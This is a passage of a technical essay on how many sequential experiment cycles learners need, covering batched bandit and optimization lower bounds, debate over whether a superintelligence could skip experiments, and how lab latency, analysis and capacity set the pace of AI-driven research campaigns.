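Even a learner that can choose where to start sometimes needs multiple cycles. In *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023) let the learner query any action in any state and get an exact answer. The learner has to evaluate a policy or find the best one. It is told that the long-run value of an action is a weighted sum of d features, but it is not told the weights. Johnson et al. prove that the learner needs at least on the order of log log d batches if the total number of queries is polynomial in d.

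Each answer gives the learner an equation for the weights, because the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In the hard cases, the features of the next state partly cancel those of the current one, so the equation does not constrain some combinations of weights. If the first batch has fewer than exponentially many questions, it can leave about d^(1/4) dimensions of the weights completely unknown. The learner can then concentrate on those, but the second batch can still leave about d^(1/16) dimensions unknown, and the third about d^(1/64), until the unknown part is small enough to search exhaustively.

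With a million features, about 32 dimensions remain after one batch and about two after the next, so this theorem requires only two or three batches at any realistic size. The true minimum could be much higher. Johnson and colleagues show that d questions asked one at a time are enough to evaluate a policy when the features cover all directions, but they leave open whether log log d batches would suffice. They also note that a stronger result about packing subspaces would raise their lower bound to order log d. The bound does not apply when the set of actions is finite.

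In the two-world argument for bandits, the learner needs more cycles because noisy results leave it unsure which arm is better. Johnson and colleagues remove the noise, but the learner still needs more cycles because it can't tell which questions will be informative.

### One rule for many populations

A hospital group might want a single diagnostic rule that works well at all of its k hospitals. It should collect more data from any hospitals where diagnoses are harder to predict, but it doesn't know in advance which those are. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, work out how many samples such a learner needs if it can collect them in r rounds.

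Suppose first that some available rule makes no errors at any hospital. Let ε be the error rate the learner will accept, and let d now measure the complexity of the set of rules it chooses from (its VC dimension). The number of samples is then about

$$\frac{d\,k^{\Theta(1/r)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where the exponent of k lies between 1/r and 2/r, up to logarithmic factors. The learner also needs about k/ε samples to check every hospital. One round takes about dk/ε samples, and on the order of log k rounds are necessary and sufficient to reach the minimum of about (d + k)/ε.

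The algorithm is a form of boosting. In each round, it fits a rule to a weighted mixture of data from all the hospitals, tests that rule at each hospital, and gives more weight to the hospitals where the rule did badly. The final rule is a majority vote of the rules from all the rounds.

The proof that extra rounds are necessary uses hospitals at several levels of difficulty. Suppose there are 10,000 hospitals. One needs a million samples, 100 need 10,000 each, and the rest need only 100 each. With three rounds, the learner can proceed as follows:

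- take 100 samples at every hospital, which is enough to deal with the easy ones;
- take 10,000 samples at each of the 101 that remain;
- take a million samples at the last one.

Each round takes about a million samples, so three rounds take about three million. With two rounds, the learner has to skip a stage. It can take a million samples at each of the 101 suspects or start with 10,000 at every hospital, and either way it needs about 100 million. With one round, it needs 10 billion. Here too, a learner that can take enough samples needs only one round, so the extra rounds only reduce the number of samples needed.

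When no rule is perfect everywhere, the best known method uses about √k rounds to reach the minimum number of samples, which in this case is about (d + k)/ε². Ignoring constants, 10,000 hospitals would take 100 rounds, compared with about nine in the easier case. Earlier methods with this sample size needed more rounds as the permitted error shrank. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the number of rounds must grow as some power of k within an abstract framework that covers most existing methods. A learner that works differently might still need far fewer rounds.

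### Choosing a set of items

Suppose a city wants to place 1,000 sensors among a million possible sites. A sensor adds less information when others already cover the same area. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and they also describe problems in marketing, survey design and summarizing data. Because a sensor's value depends on which others have been chosen, the city can't just score every site once and take the top 1,000.

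The standard greedy method adds the best remaining item, measures again and repeats. It guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value but takes 1,000 rounds. Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, give a method that guarantees almost a third of the best possible value in on the order of log n rounds for n items, if each round can measure a number of sets polynomial in n.

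The method measures many random sets of the remaining items. If a typical set adds enough value, it keeps the best set. Otherwise, it discards every item that adds little on average, which removes a constant fraction of the items at once. Later algorithms matched the 63% guarantee, also using on the order of log n rounds.

No method can work with far fewer rounds than this. Balkanski and Singer prove that with log n/(12 log log n) rounds and polynomially many measurements in each, no algorithm can reliably achieve more than 1/log n of the best value. For a million items, this number of rounds is less than one, so the theorem rules nothing out at that size. It shows that the minimum number of rounds grows almost as fast as log n, but the evidence that a practical problem needs 10 or 20 rounds is weak.

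### Optimizing many variables at once

Parallel trials can help even less with some problems in continuous optimization. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a learner that keeps going downhill eventually gets close to the lowest point. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly measuring the slope and taking a step downhill. If the function can have sharp creases, the error of gradient descent after r steps is of order 1/√r, as a fraction of the most the function could vary across the region.

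With one measurement at a time, no method beats gradient descent's rate until the number of steps reaches the number of variables, d. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019) show in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* that if each round can make any polynomial number of measurements in parallel, gradient descent remains optimal for up to about √d rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Beyond that, parallel methods can do better.

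With a million variables, polynomially many parallel measurements therefore don't make the error fall at a faster rate during the first 1,000 rounds or so, by which point it is about 3%. Reaching an error of 5% takes on the order of 400 rounds. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, as long as the total stays under about 1,000.

The reason is much the same as for the lock. An earlier construction, from *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018), uses a function defined by a long hidden string of plus and minus signs, divided into blocks. The function's value at any point depends on only one block. Until the learner knows the first block, almost every point it can choose gives information about that block alone. Once it knows the first, it can choose points that reveal the second, and so on. A lucky guess could skip a block, but with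 many variables the chance is so small that even polynomially many guesses are unlikely to succeed.

Their proof covers a smaller range, about d^(1/3) rounds. They credit Arkadi Nemirovski with a similar result from the 1990s. Their proof also gives explicit constants. With a million variables, the guaranteed error falls to zero after about ten rounds, and with a trillion variables, after about 700. As with the other theorems, the range in the formula is much wider than the range the proof establishes at practical sizes.

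Nemirovski also considered how many rounds a learner needs for very high precision. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) describes his conjecture for functions on a cube. With K measurements per round and a permitted error of ε, he expected the minimum to be of order

$$\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln K}.$$

A learner that makes one measurement at a time needs on the order of d ln(1/ε) measurements. If the conjecture is right, parallel measurements reduce the number of cycles by only a factor of ln K, as they do for the lock.

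These limits weaken when the problem has fewer variables or more structure. With few variables, the learner can make a number of measurements exponential in d and cover the whole region with a fine grid. If the function is a sum of many parts, such as the total error over a data set, parallel computers can compute different parts of the slope at the same time. This makes each step faster, but the steps must still happen one after another.

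### A learner that forgets its results

A learner that keeps too few records can also need many cycles. With continuous feedback, a bandit learner needs only about log T bits of memory, enough for a few counts and averages, to come close to the best worst-case regret. With batched feedback, Huang and colleagues proved that a learner with K arms and W bits of memory needs at least K/W batches, so one with only about log T bits needs as many batches as arms, up to logarithmic factors.

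For a million arms and 10²⁴ trials, log₂ T is about 80 bits, so the minimum is on the order of 12,500 batches. With unlimited memory, six batches would keep the excess factor below two. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1, the theorem applies only above 10²³ trials for a million arms and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 100 arms.

The matching algorithm needs extra batches because its memory can hold only a small group of arms at a time. It stores the best arm so far and compares it with as many challengers as its memory can hold. It then keeps the winner, discards the rest and moves on to the next group. With more memory, it can test larger groups and so needs fewer batches.

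For continuous options, the number of arms depends on how finely the learner needs to search. Lyu and Huang prove that with d settings and at least about log T bits, the number of batches needed is the larger of

$$\log\log T\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{T^{d/(d+2)}}{W},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With two settings, a trillion trials and 40 bits, the second expression is 25,000. Each bit of memory the learner adds reduces the number of batches until W reaches about T^(d/(d+2)), which is a million bits in this example, or 125 kilobytes.

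### Batches needed for each problem

The counts below omit constant factors and, except for the lock, are for the worst case. "Polynomial" means the number of trials may grow as any fixed power of the problem's size.

| Problem | Trials allowed per batch | Batches required |
|---|---|---|
| Lock with H digits of d values each | N | H/log_d N |
| Low worst-case regret with finite, continuous or context-dependent options, or heavy tails | Any number, T in total | log log T |
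| Near-optimal policy for episodes of H steps, d features | N episodes, polynomial | At least H/log_d(NH); H are enough if some policy can explore every direction |
| The same, without random mixing of policies | N episodes, polynomial | dH |
| Low regret over episodes of H steps | Any number, T steps in total | At least H/log_d T + log log T |
| Action values linear in d features, exact answers | Polynomial in d | At least log log d |
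| One rule for k populations, perfect rule exists | About (d + k)/ε in total | log k |
| One rule for k populations, no perfect rule | About (d + k)/ε² in total | √k in the best known method |
| Submodular choice among n items | Polynomial in n | Between log n/log log n and log n |
| Convex function of d variables with creases, error δ | Polynomial in d | 1/δ², as long as this is below about √d |
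| Low regret with K arms and W bits of memory | Any number, T in total | K/W, up to logarithms; close to K when W is about log T |
| Low regret with d continuous settings and W bits | Any number, T in total | The larger of log log T and T^(d/(d+2))/W, up to logarithms |

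## Can prior knowledge or greater skill reduce the number of cycles?

A more capable learner might analyse its results better, or it might know more before the first batch starts. Only the prior knowledge can lower the minimum number of cycles. The lower bounds hold even for a learner that analyses every result perfectly, but they apply only to one that starts out knowing neither the gap nor which arm is better.

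### Knowing the size of the gap

The clearest case of prior knowledge reducing the number of cycles is the one-cycle plan that Perchet and colleagues describe for a known gap. The learner still has to find out which arm is better, but it knows how long that will take, so it can skip most of the cycles on the geometric grid, which are only needed to find out when to stop.

Knowing the gap roughly is nearly as useful as knowing it exactly. The number of trials needed to detect a gap Δ grows as 1/Δ², so a learner that knows the gap to within a factor of two knows the right length for the first batch to within a factor of four. It can plan for the smallest plausible gap and finish in one cycle with at most about four times the ideal regret. If it knows the gap only to within a factor of ten, the right length could vary a hundredfold. Two cycles then keep the regret within about ten times the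 ideal, compared with five for a learner that has a million trials and knows nothing about the gap.

Knowing only that the gap is small also helps in the worst case. Suppose the gap is at most g, perhaps because both arms are slight variations on the same treatment. The first batch can then be longer, since each trial in it costs at most g. Repeating the steps that led to the minimax grid gives a worst-case regret for two batches of about

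$$\left(T\sqrt{g}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For a million trials, the worst-case regret with two batches is 10,000 if the gap between the arms could be as large as 1, and about 2,150 if the gap is known to be at most 0.01. Three batches without that knowledge achieve about 2,700, so knowing the bound reduces regret slightly more than adding a third batch does.

### Knowing how hard the problem is

In pure exploration, a learner can run one enormous batch if wasted trials don't matter. To use few trials, it has to know how many are enough. In *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, Adrienne Tuynman and Rémy Degenne work out how many batches a learner needs when it is uncertain of that number.

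A number D measures the difficulty of a problem. Even with continuous feedback, finding the right answer with an error probability of at most δ takes at least about D × log(1/δ) trials when δ is small. For two arms with normally distributed results and a standard deviation of 1, D is 8/Δ², where Δ is the gap between their means. D is therefore 32 for a gap of 0.5 and 80,000 for a gap of 0.01.

Their algorithm starts from D₀, the lowest difficulty for which the learner wants to be efficient. It tries all the arms equally often and uses the results to work out how hard the problem could still be. If the answer is harder than its current guess, it doubles the guess and collects more data. Otherwise, it runs a batch that should be large enough to finish, giving more trials to the arms that are harder to tell apart. On average this takes about

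$$\log_2\frac{D}{D_0}+5$$

batches. A learner that must be ready for a gap of 0.5 but faces a gap of 0.01 needs about 16. Each doubling of the possible difficulty adds about one batch. If the learner knows the difficulty exactly, the logarithm is zero and about five batches are enough, because it still has to find out which arms are close to the best. With only two arms there is nothing more to find out, and a single batch will do. For a gap of 0.1 and an error of 5%, that batch needs about 1,080 trials.

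Tuynman and Degenne also prove a lower bound on the number of batches that grows almost as fast as log(D/D₀). It applies to any algorithm whose number of trials stays close to the ideal over the whole range of difficulties, but it is weak at practical sizes. For two arms and a permitted error of 5%, the published formula implies a minimum of two batches only once the difficulties span a factor of about 10²⁹. The evidence that a learner might need 16 batches therefore comes from how this algorithm works, and a better one might need fewer.

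The three-batch method that Jin and colleagues tested against Track-and-Stop does not require the difficulty to be known in advance. This is consistent with the lower bound because the method's guarantee holds only as the permitted error approaches zero. In that limit, nearly all the trials go into making certain of the answer. The learner can therefore measure any particular gap, and so find out how hard the problem is, in a first batch that is a negligible part of the total.

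The three-batch guarantee becomes useful only when the permitted error, δ, is extremely small. In the proof, the first batch gives each arm √log(1/δ) trials. For a permitted error of one in 10 billion, this is about five trials per arm, far too few to measure a gap of 0.1. Reaching 100 trials per arm would require a permitted error of about 10^(−4,343). At ordinary error levels, the guarantee doesn't usefully limit the number of trials, so Tuynman and Degenne's lower bound doesn't rule the method out.

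Jin and colleagues give a second algorithm for a fixed error level. It uses on the order of log(1/Δ) batches, where Δ is now the gap between the best two arms, so it too needs more batches as the problem gets harder. Tuynman and Degenne compared it with their own algorithm on problems with ten arms and a permitted error of 5%. Over 1,000 runs, the two used similarly few batches, but Jin and colleagues' algorithm used more trials. Its batches seem too large for an error level that experimenters commonly use.

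### Not knowing how often the arms are nearly tied

Not knowing how difficult the problem is also raises regret when the best arm depends on the case. The difficulty depends on how often the two arms are nearly tied, which is described by a margin parameter that is higher when near-ties are rarer. With continuous feedback, a learner can do just as well without knowing this parameter, but *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* proves that this is no longer true with few batches.

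The paper compares two learners with the same number of batches, only one of which knows the margin parameter. At some level of difficulty, the learner that doesn't know it has regret higher by a factor of at least about T^ψ, where ψ depends on the number of batches and is always positive. The values below come from solving the paper's equations for cases that differ in one characteristic, with average results that change at a bounded rate. The factors ignore constants and logarithms.

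| Batches | ψ | Factor lost, 10⁶ trials | Factor lost, 10¹² trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 28 | 760 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

With two batches and a million trials, the best compromise is a first batch of about 28 trials. If one arm is clearly better in every case, a learner that knew this would need on the order of one trial, so 28 is about 28 times too many. If near-ties occur but are rare, a first batch of about 4,000 would have kept the regret near 4,000. With a first batch of 28, the learner makes so many mistakes that its regret is about 110,000, again about 28 times higher. A longer first batch would do better with rare near-ties but worse when one arm is always clearly better, and a shorter one would do the reverse.

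The loss shrinks quickly as batches are added and, apart from logarithmic factors, disappears with on the order of log log T batches. Knowledge and cycles are therefore partly interchangeable in this model. But the paper notes that even continuous feedback cannot in general make up for not knowing how smoothly the average results vary from case to case.

### Could an ideal reasoner do without most experiments?

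Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a bolder argument in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, which is that a sufficiently intelligent reasoner would need very few observations of any kind. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. The flickering then stops for ten years. The bits form a grid that seems to show objects in a five-dimensional space. From a few more grids, ten years apart, scientists work out much of the physics of that space.

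Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He suggests that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He judges efficiency against Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, favours the simpler ones and updates their probabilities with each new bit of data.

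He accepts that this method has limits, because one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit unrelated to some quantity provides no information about it. These limits are severe for noisy experiments. Suppose two arms are equally likely to be the better one, the gap between them is 0.01, and the results have a standard deviation of 1. One trial then provides only about 0.00002 bits of information about which arm is better, so even an ideal reasoner would need at least 55,000 trials to gain the one bit that settles the question.

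The scientists in the story also have to wait for data. The first grid leaves them with two leading theories, and the best minds on Earth cannot decide between them in ten years of thought. The first 128 bits of the second grid rule out one theory, and the third grid forces a major revision of the other.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The physicist grants that a few frames would reveal a great deal, perhaps including the existence of solid objects in three dimensions, but further frames of the same apple add less and less. A video of two falling apples shows them moving downwards side by side, with no visible pull between them. This fits Newton's theory, but it would also fit if the ground pulled on everything equally or the camera were aboard an accelerating spaceship.

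In terms of the two-world argument, the video looks the same in all of these worlds, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. The apples attract each other, but at half a metre apart, each moves only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds as a result, far less than a breeze would move it. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century with a heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal argues that somebody has to build an experiment like this on purpose, because the necessary data would never turn up by accident.

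titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would find general relativity fairly probable. If it would only have thought of the theory, the claim is much easier to accept, since the equations are short and a mathematician could invent them without any data. Having the right hypothesis on the list is still valuable. It lets the learner design an experiment that separates the leading candidates straight away, where a less imaginative learner might spend several cycles discovering what to test. But the learner still has to run that experiment.

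Another reply, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, illustrates the limit with a simpler case. If someone says that they have three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. The essay adds that real reasoners will infer less than their data allow, because finding the answer may take an impractical amount of computation. The batch theorems do not account for the computation required.

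### What existing data and simulators can settle

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a more moderate position in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book. They agree that even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results, but argue that more thought can often replace a test. They list several ways to do this, which affect the number of cycles differently.

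One way to try to save cycles is to run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, and another is to combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. The theorems already allow for both, so neither lowers the minimum. A third way is to prepare for each of the ten most likely answers and skip the test. This saves a cycle, but the number of combinations to prepare for grows tenfold with each test skipped, reaching 1,000 after three in a row. Similarly, a learner can skip ahead on the digit lock only by trying every combination of the digits in between.

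Existing data can remove cycles without this drawback if they already contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares give general relativity as an example. Astronomers photographed the eclipse of 1919 to test whether the sun bends starlight as Einstein predicted, but his theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. Careful thinkers could therefore accept it before the eclipse. This is good evidence that a capable reasoner can sometimes skip a confirming experiment. It is weaker evidence that a reasoner needs few observations, because the measurements of Mercury came from centuries of precise astronomy, as titotal points out.

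Old data may cover too few of the arms, so that the best one hardly appears, or may come from conditions that differ from the present ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these as the central challenges of learning from old data. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, study how a difference in conditions affects a bandit learner. Their example is a company that is launching a product in Singapore and has past sales data from the United States.

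If the old and new conditions are the same, each old result is as good as a new one, and with enough of them the learner doesn't need to explore. If the learner has no bound on how much conditions may have changed, Cheung and Lyu prove that any policy that does substantially better than a standard algorithm when the old data are accurate must do worse than it in some case where the data are misleading. This holds even with unlimited old data and feedback after every trial, so it also applies to batched learners.

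Suppose a huge set of old results shows arm 2 to be worse by 0.1. Over a million new trials, a learner that ignores these results has a regret of about 92, up to a constant factor. One that relies on them completely and never tries arm 2 has no regret if they are right. If conditions have changed and arm 2 is now better by 0.1, that learner's regret is 100,000 and it never detects the change. It could check by trying arm 2 occasionally, but a reliable check takes about as many trials as relying on the old results was meant to save.

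The learner needs a limit on the possible change. If neither arm's average can have moved by more than 0.03, arm 2 is still worse by at least 0.04, and the learner can drop it without any new trials. If each average could have moved by 0.06, the order may have reversed. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm uses such a limit automatically. It calculates two optimistic estimates for each arm, one from the new data alone and one from all the data with an allowance for the possible change, and uses the lower one.

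The same reasoning applies to a simulator, which provides unlimited data from slightly different conditions. If its maximum error is known, it can eliminate any arm that it shows to be worse than another by more than twice that error. Running it longer cannot separate the remaining arms, because the extra results have the same unknown error. Only real trials or a more accurate simulator can do that, and improving the simulator generally requires real measurements, which may need cycles of their own.

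Knowledge can save the most cycles in problems where each step depends on the last. On the lock with 30 digits, a learner that can make a million tries per batch needs five batches. Suppose it infers from past locks that each digit must be one of two particular values. A million tries then cover 19 digits instead of six, so two batches are enough, and with 1.1 billion tries per batch the learner could open the lock in one. If the seventh digit is neither of its two expected values, no try in the first batch gets more than six clicks. The learner then knows which assumption was wrong, but needs another batch to correct it.

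## How does a number of cycles become a length of time?

A cycle lasts as long as the slowest trial in its batch, plus the time it takes to analyse the results and plan the next batch. A learner with M batches settles its choice when it finishes the last of its M − 1 analyses, because the final batch goes entirely to the arm that looks best by then. Therefore

$$\text{time to a settled choice}\;\ge\;(M-1)\times(\text{latency}+\text{analysis time}).$$

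With four batches, a latency of six months and a month for each analysis, the minimum is 3 × 7 = 21 months.

In pure exploration, the learner needs the results of the last batch before it can recommend anything, so M batches take M full cycles. A laboratory that tests 100 designs side by side in one batch has its answer after one cycle.

### What the formula assumes

The formula applies to a fixed set of arms under stable conditions. If researchers add a new treatment halfway through, testing it takes further cycles. If the patients or their usual care change over ten years, results from the early batches may no longer apply, so a longer schedule is riskier.

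The formula also assumes that a batch can hold any number of trials, and that the learner has each batch's results before starting the next. Many experimenters start new trials while they wait. With unlimited capacity, doing so doesn't shorten the minimum time for a given worst-case regret. A trial can use only the results of trials that started at least one latency earlier, so the number of trials the learner can safely start still grows by the same recursion, with one step per latency.

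Overlapping batches can shorten a trial, but it reduces the feedback available to later batches. In Mukherjee and Wason's four-stage trial, each stage takes six months to recruit and each outcome takes a year. If the trial paused recruitment after each stage to wait for outcomes, each cycle would take 18 months, and the last stage would begin after four and a half years. Continuous recruitment could enroll all 800 patients in two years, but would lose most of the feedback.

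### From three hours to 57 years

The next table applies the formula to a million trials, assuming analysis takes no time. As earlier sections showed, four batches keep worst-case regret close to the fully sequential rate, and 14 to 20 keep regret close to the sequential rate at every gap, ignoring constants. The times were calculated by multiplication and don't appear in any of the papers.

| Latency | 4 batches (3 cycles) | 14 batches (13 cycles) | 20 batches (19 cycles) |
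|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3 hours | 13 hours | 19 hours |
| One week | 3 weeks | 13 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Six months | 1.5 years | 6.5 years | 9.5 years |
| Three years | 9 years | 39 years | 57 years |

Latency affects the total time much more than the number of trials does. With a six-month latency, going from a million trials to a trillion adds six months to the four-batch schedule and seven to ten years to the other two schedules.

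Latency also varies widely between fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

The times for 14 and 20 batches are upper limits, because a learner on the geometric grid stops analysing once it commits. With 20 batches and a six-month latency, it commits after three years for a gap of 0.5, five years for a gap of 0.1 and eight years for a gap of 0.01.

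With a gap of 0.5, the four-batch schedule would commit after its first batch, at six months. The 20-batch schedule has lower regret because it treats only about 60 patients before committing, compared with 1,600 in the four-batch schedule, but it takes three years to do so. Regret doesn't measure how long everyone else has to wait, so when delay itself causes harm, a schedule with fewer, larger batches can be better despite its higher regret.

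### A trial with six-month outcomes

Perchet and colleagues estimate that the HIV counselling study would take 1.5 years with minimax batches and 28 years with UCB2. They count six months for every batch, including the last. By the formula above, the choice would be settled after one year with the three minimax batches and after 27.5 years with the 56 batches of UCB2.

Recruitment adds to these times. The real trial enrolled its 5,012 patients in about nine months. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the batches in a three-batch minimax grid for that many patients end near patients 130, 1,480 and 5,012. At the same rate, the investigators would spend nearly three months recruiting the first two batches and 12 months waiting for outcomes, so they would settle their choice after about 15 months.

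The real trial, which was a single batch, also took about 15 months, with nine to recruit patients and six to wait for outcomes. Batching would not have delayed the decision. The decision would have rested on 1,480 patients instead of 5,012, which is much weaker evidence, but the other roughly 3,500 would have received whichever option looked better. The whole study would have taken longer, with the last outcomes arriving after about 27 months.

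Perchet and colleagues point out that cancer trials often measure survival after one or three years, so a six-month wait is not unusually long. With three-year survival as the outcome, a trial with three batches would settle the choice after six years, and one with 56 batches would settle it after 165 years.

### What faster analysis saves

Suppose each cycle takes six months of waiting and six months of analysis, so three cycles take three years. Even instant analysis would only reduce this to a year and a half, because the waiting would remain. If the wait is still six months but analysis takes a week, making the analysis instant saves less than 4% of the time.

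By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process saves at most the share of time that part takes. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies this limit to research projects. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The essay lists slower steps, including 12 to 18 months to win a grant, many months to breed mice with the right genes, and separate approvals for work on people, animals and pathogens.

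Such delays matter more if they recur every cycle. A single 15-month wait for a grant adds the same 15 months however many cycles follow. A two-month ethics review in each cycle adds six months to a schedule with three cycles and more than three years to one with 19.

Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. To cut waiting time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Advance approval replaces a delay in every cycle with a single delay at the start. At 24 hours per cycle, 19 cycles would take 19 days if the effects being measured appear within a day.

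### What limited capacity adds

Few laboratories could run the minimax grid at full size. With four batches and a million trials, the first batch has 1,600 trials, the third about 335,000 and the fourth about 602,000. A laboratory that can run at most B trials per cycle needs at least T/B batches to run T trials. If B is 10,000, a million trials need at least 100 batches instead of four. At one week per batch, that is nearly two years instead of a month.

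Only some of those batches delay the choice. Under the four-batch plan, the learner settles its choice after 398,000 trials, or about 40 runs of 10,000, and the remaining 60 runs only apply it. The learner can also analyse every run, so it may be able to stop much earlier. The time then depends on how many trials it takes to detect the gap. Dividing that number by the capacity gives the following minimum numbers of cycles, ignoring constants and assuming a horizon of a million trials.

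| Trials per cycle | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 920 | 46,000 |
| 96 (one standard laboratory plate) | 1 | 10 | 480 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An algorithm that isn't given the gap may need more cycles than this, because it also has to determine when to stop. The gaps here are measured in standard deviations of a single result, so a more precise instrument turns the same physical difference into a larger gap. Halving the noise cuts the number of trials to a quarter, which can save as much time as quadrupling capacity.

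A robotic chemistry laboratory may be able to run only one experiment at a time. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on self-driving laboratories, includes a plan for one night of experiments to improve a reaction's yield. Each experiment takes 0.8 to 1 hour, so 10 to 13 fit in a 10.8-hour window. Some measurements fail their quality checks, and every retry takes another slot, so the expected number of valid results is eight to ten, or five to eight if many fail. Each new experiment can use all earlier results, so the laboratory has continuous feedback but very few trials. A second reactor would nearly double its output, whereas faster analysis would save only part of each hour.

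When trials are short, adding capacity can save a lot of time. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents propose and test changes to how machine-learning models are trained. A single agent completed 2.26 trials per hour, and ten agents sharing their results completed 18.15, about 80% of ten times the single-agent rate. At those rates, 200 trials take about 11 hours instead of 88.

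Each of the ten agents completes only about 20 trials in a row during those 11 hours. The work finishes in an eighth of the time, but the longest sequence of trials in which each can build on the last falls from 200 to about 20. The paper notes that results help the next proposal only if enough of them arrive before the search ends.

### Four rounds in four weeks

Papers on several recent laboratory campaigns report both the number of rounds and the number of trials in each. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the fastest campaigns, which improved two enzymes in four rounds over four weeks. A machine-learning model chose the variants, and a robotic laboratory at the University of Illinois made and tested them. The first round tested 180 variants of each enzyme, and each later round tested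 about 90, or one plate.

A full round takes up to seven days, because the laboratory has to alter the DNA, grow bacteria that carry it, produce the enzyme and measure its activity. Four such rounds account for the whole four weeks, so laboratory latency determined how long the project took. To shorten each round, the researchers had developed a way of altering the DNA that is about 95% accurate, so they could check the sequences of only a sample of variants instead of interrupting the round to check them all. They also reused the short DNA pieces that introduce each mutation, so they rarely had to wait for new ones.

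Larger batches would not easily have replaced the later rounds, because each round added one mutation to combinations that had done well so far. Testing every set of four of the original 180 mutations in one batch would have required about 42 million variants, compared with fewer than 450.

Activity rose in every round. In the screening test, the best variant of one enzyme was 2.1, 3, 4.3 and then 5.1 times as active as the original. The best variant of the other was 2.6, 7.5, 9 and then 11.1 times as active. The fourth round still improved activity by about a fifth for both enzymes, so the researchers probably stopped before finding the best possible enzyme.

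### Six rounds in six months

A much larger campaign took longer per round, even though its trials were quicker. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds, a test protein cost $422 per gram to make, 40% below the lowest published figure of $698.

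The six rounds contained 7,502, 1,656, 3,586, 3,211, 4,244 and 7,809 different mixtures. The laboratory usually left each mixture to react for 20 hours. Six reactions of that length, run one after another, take five days, but the campaign lasted six months.

Most of the time must therefore have gone to other things. After repeated tests in the first round agreed poorly, staff changed several chemical stocks so the robots could dispense them more accurately. They later bought new ingredients GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. Before the fourth round, they gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that reported the lowest cost at the time. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, which is more than 20 times the usual reaction time.

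Preparation between rounds seems to have been the main constraint, and limited laboratory capacity a lesser one. When the laboratory was busy, some mixtures had to stay in the incubator for up to 30 hours. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) confirms that people were still needed to improve protocols and handle chemicals. A faster model could have designed the next plates sooner, but preparing a new cell extract would have taken just as long.

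Money limited the size of the rounds more directly than their number. Smith and colleagues report that chemicals and disposable equipment, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. OpenAI describes the cost of chemicals as the limiting factor when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions. A fixed budget therefore acts like a limit on capacity, because it pays for a certain number of trials, which the laboratory can divide into few or many rounds.

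The campaign does not test the bandit theorems. Its ingredients and methods changed along the way, so a mixture that failed in the second round might have worked in the fifth. Its first batch was also nearly as large as its last, whereas a six-batch minimax grid for the same total would start with fewer than 200 trials. A large first batch makes sense when a bad mixture wastes only its ingredients.

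### What set the pace

Each cycle of antibody development takes longer. Twist Bioscience (2025), which supplied DNA for the Lab-in-the-loop campaign, reports that the researchers could produce hundreds of results in four to six weeks. A summary of the research hosted by Twist Bioscience describes four rounds and more than 1,800 antibody variants aimed at four targets. If each round took four to six weeks, all four took about four to six months. The company sells the DNA, so it has an interest in making the process look efficient.

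The table compares these campaigns with the two examples of limited capacity. The last column is an inference from the reported times.

| Work | Rounds | Trials per round | Total time | What mainly set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes, Singh and colleagues | 4 | 180, then about 90 | 4 weeks | Laboratory latency |
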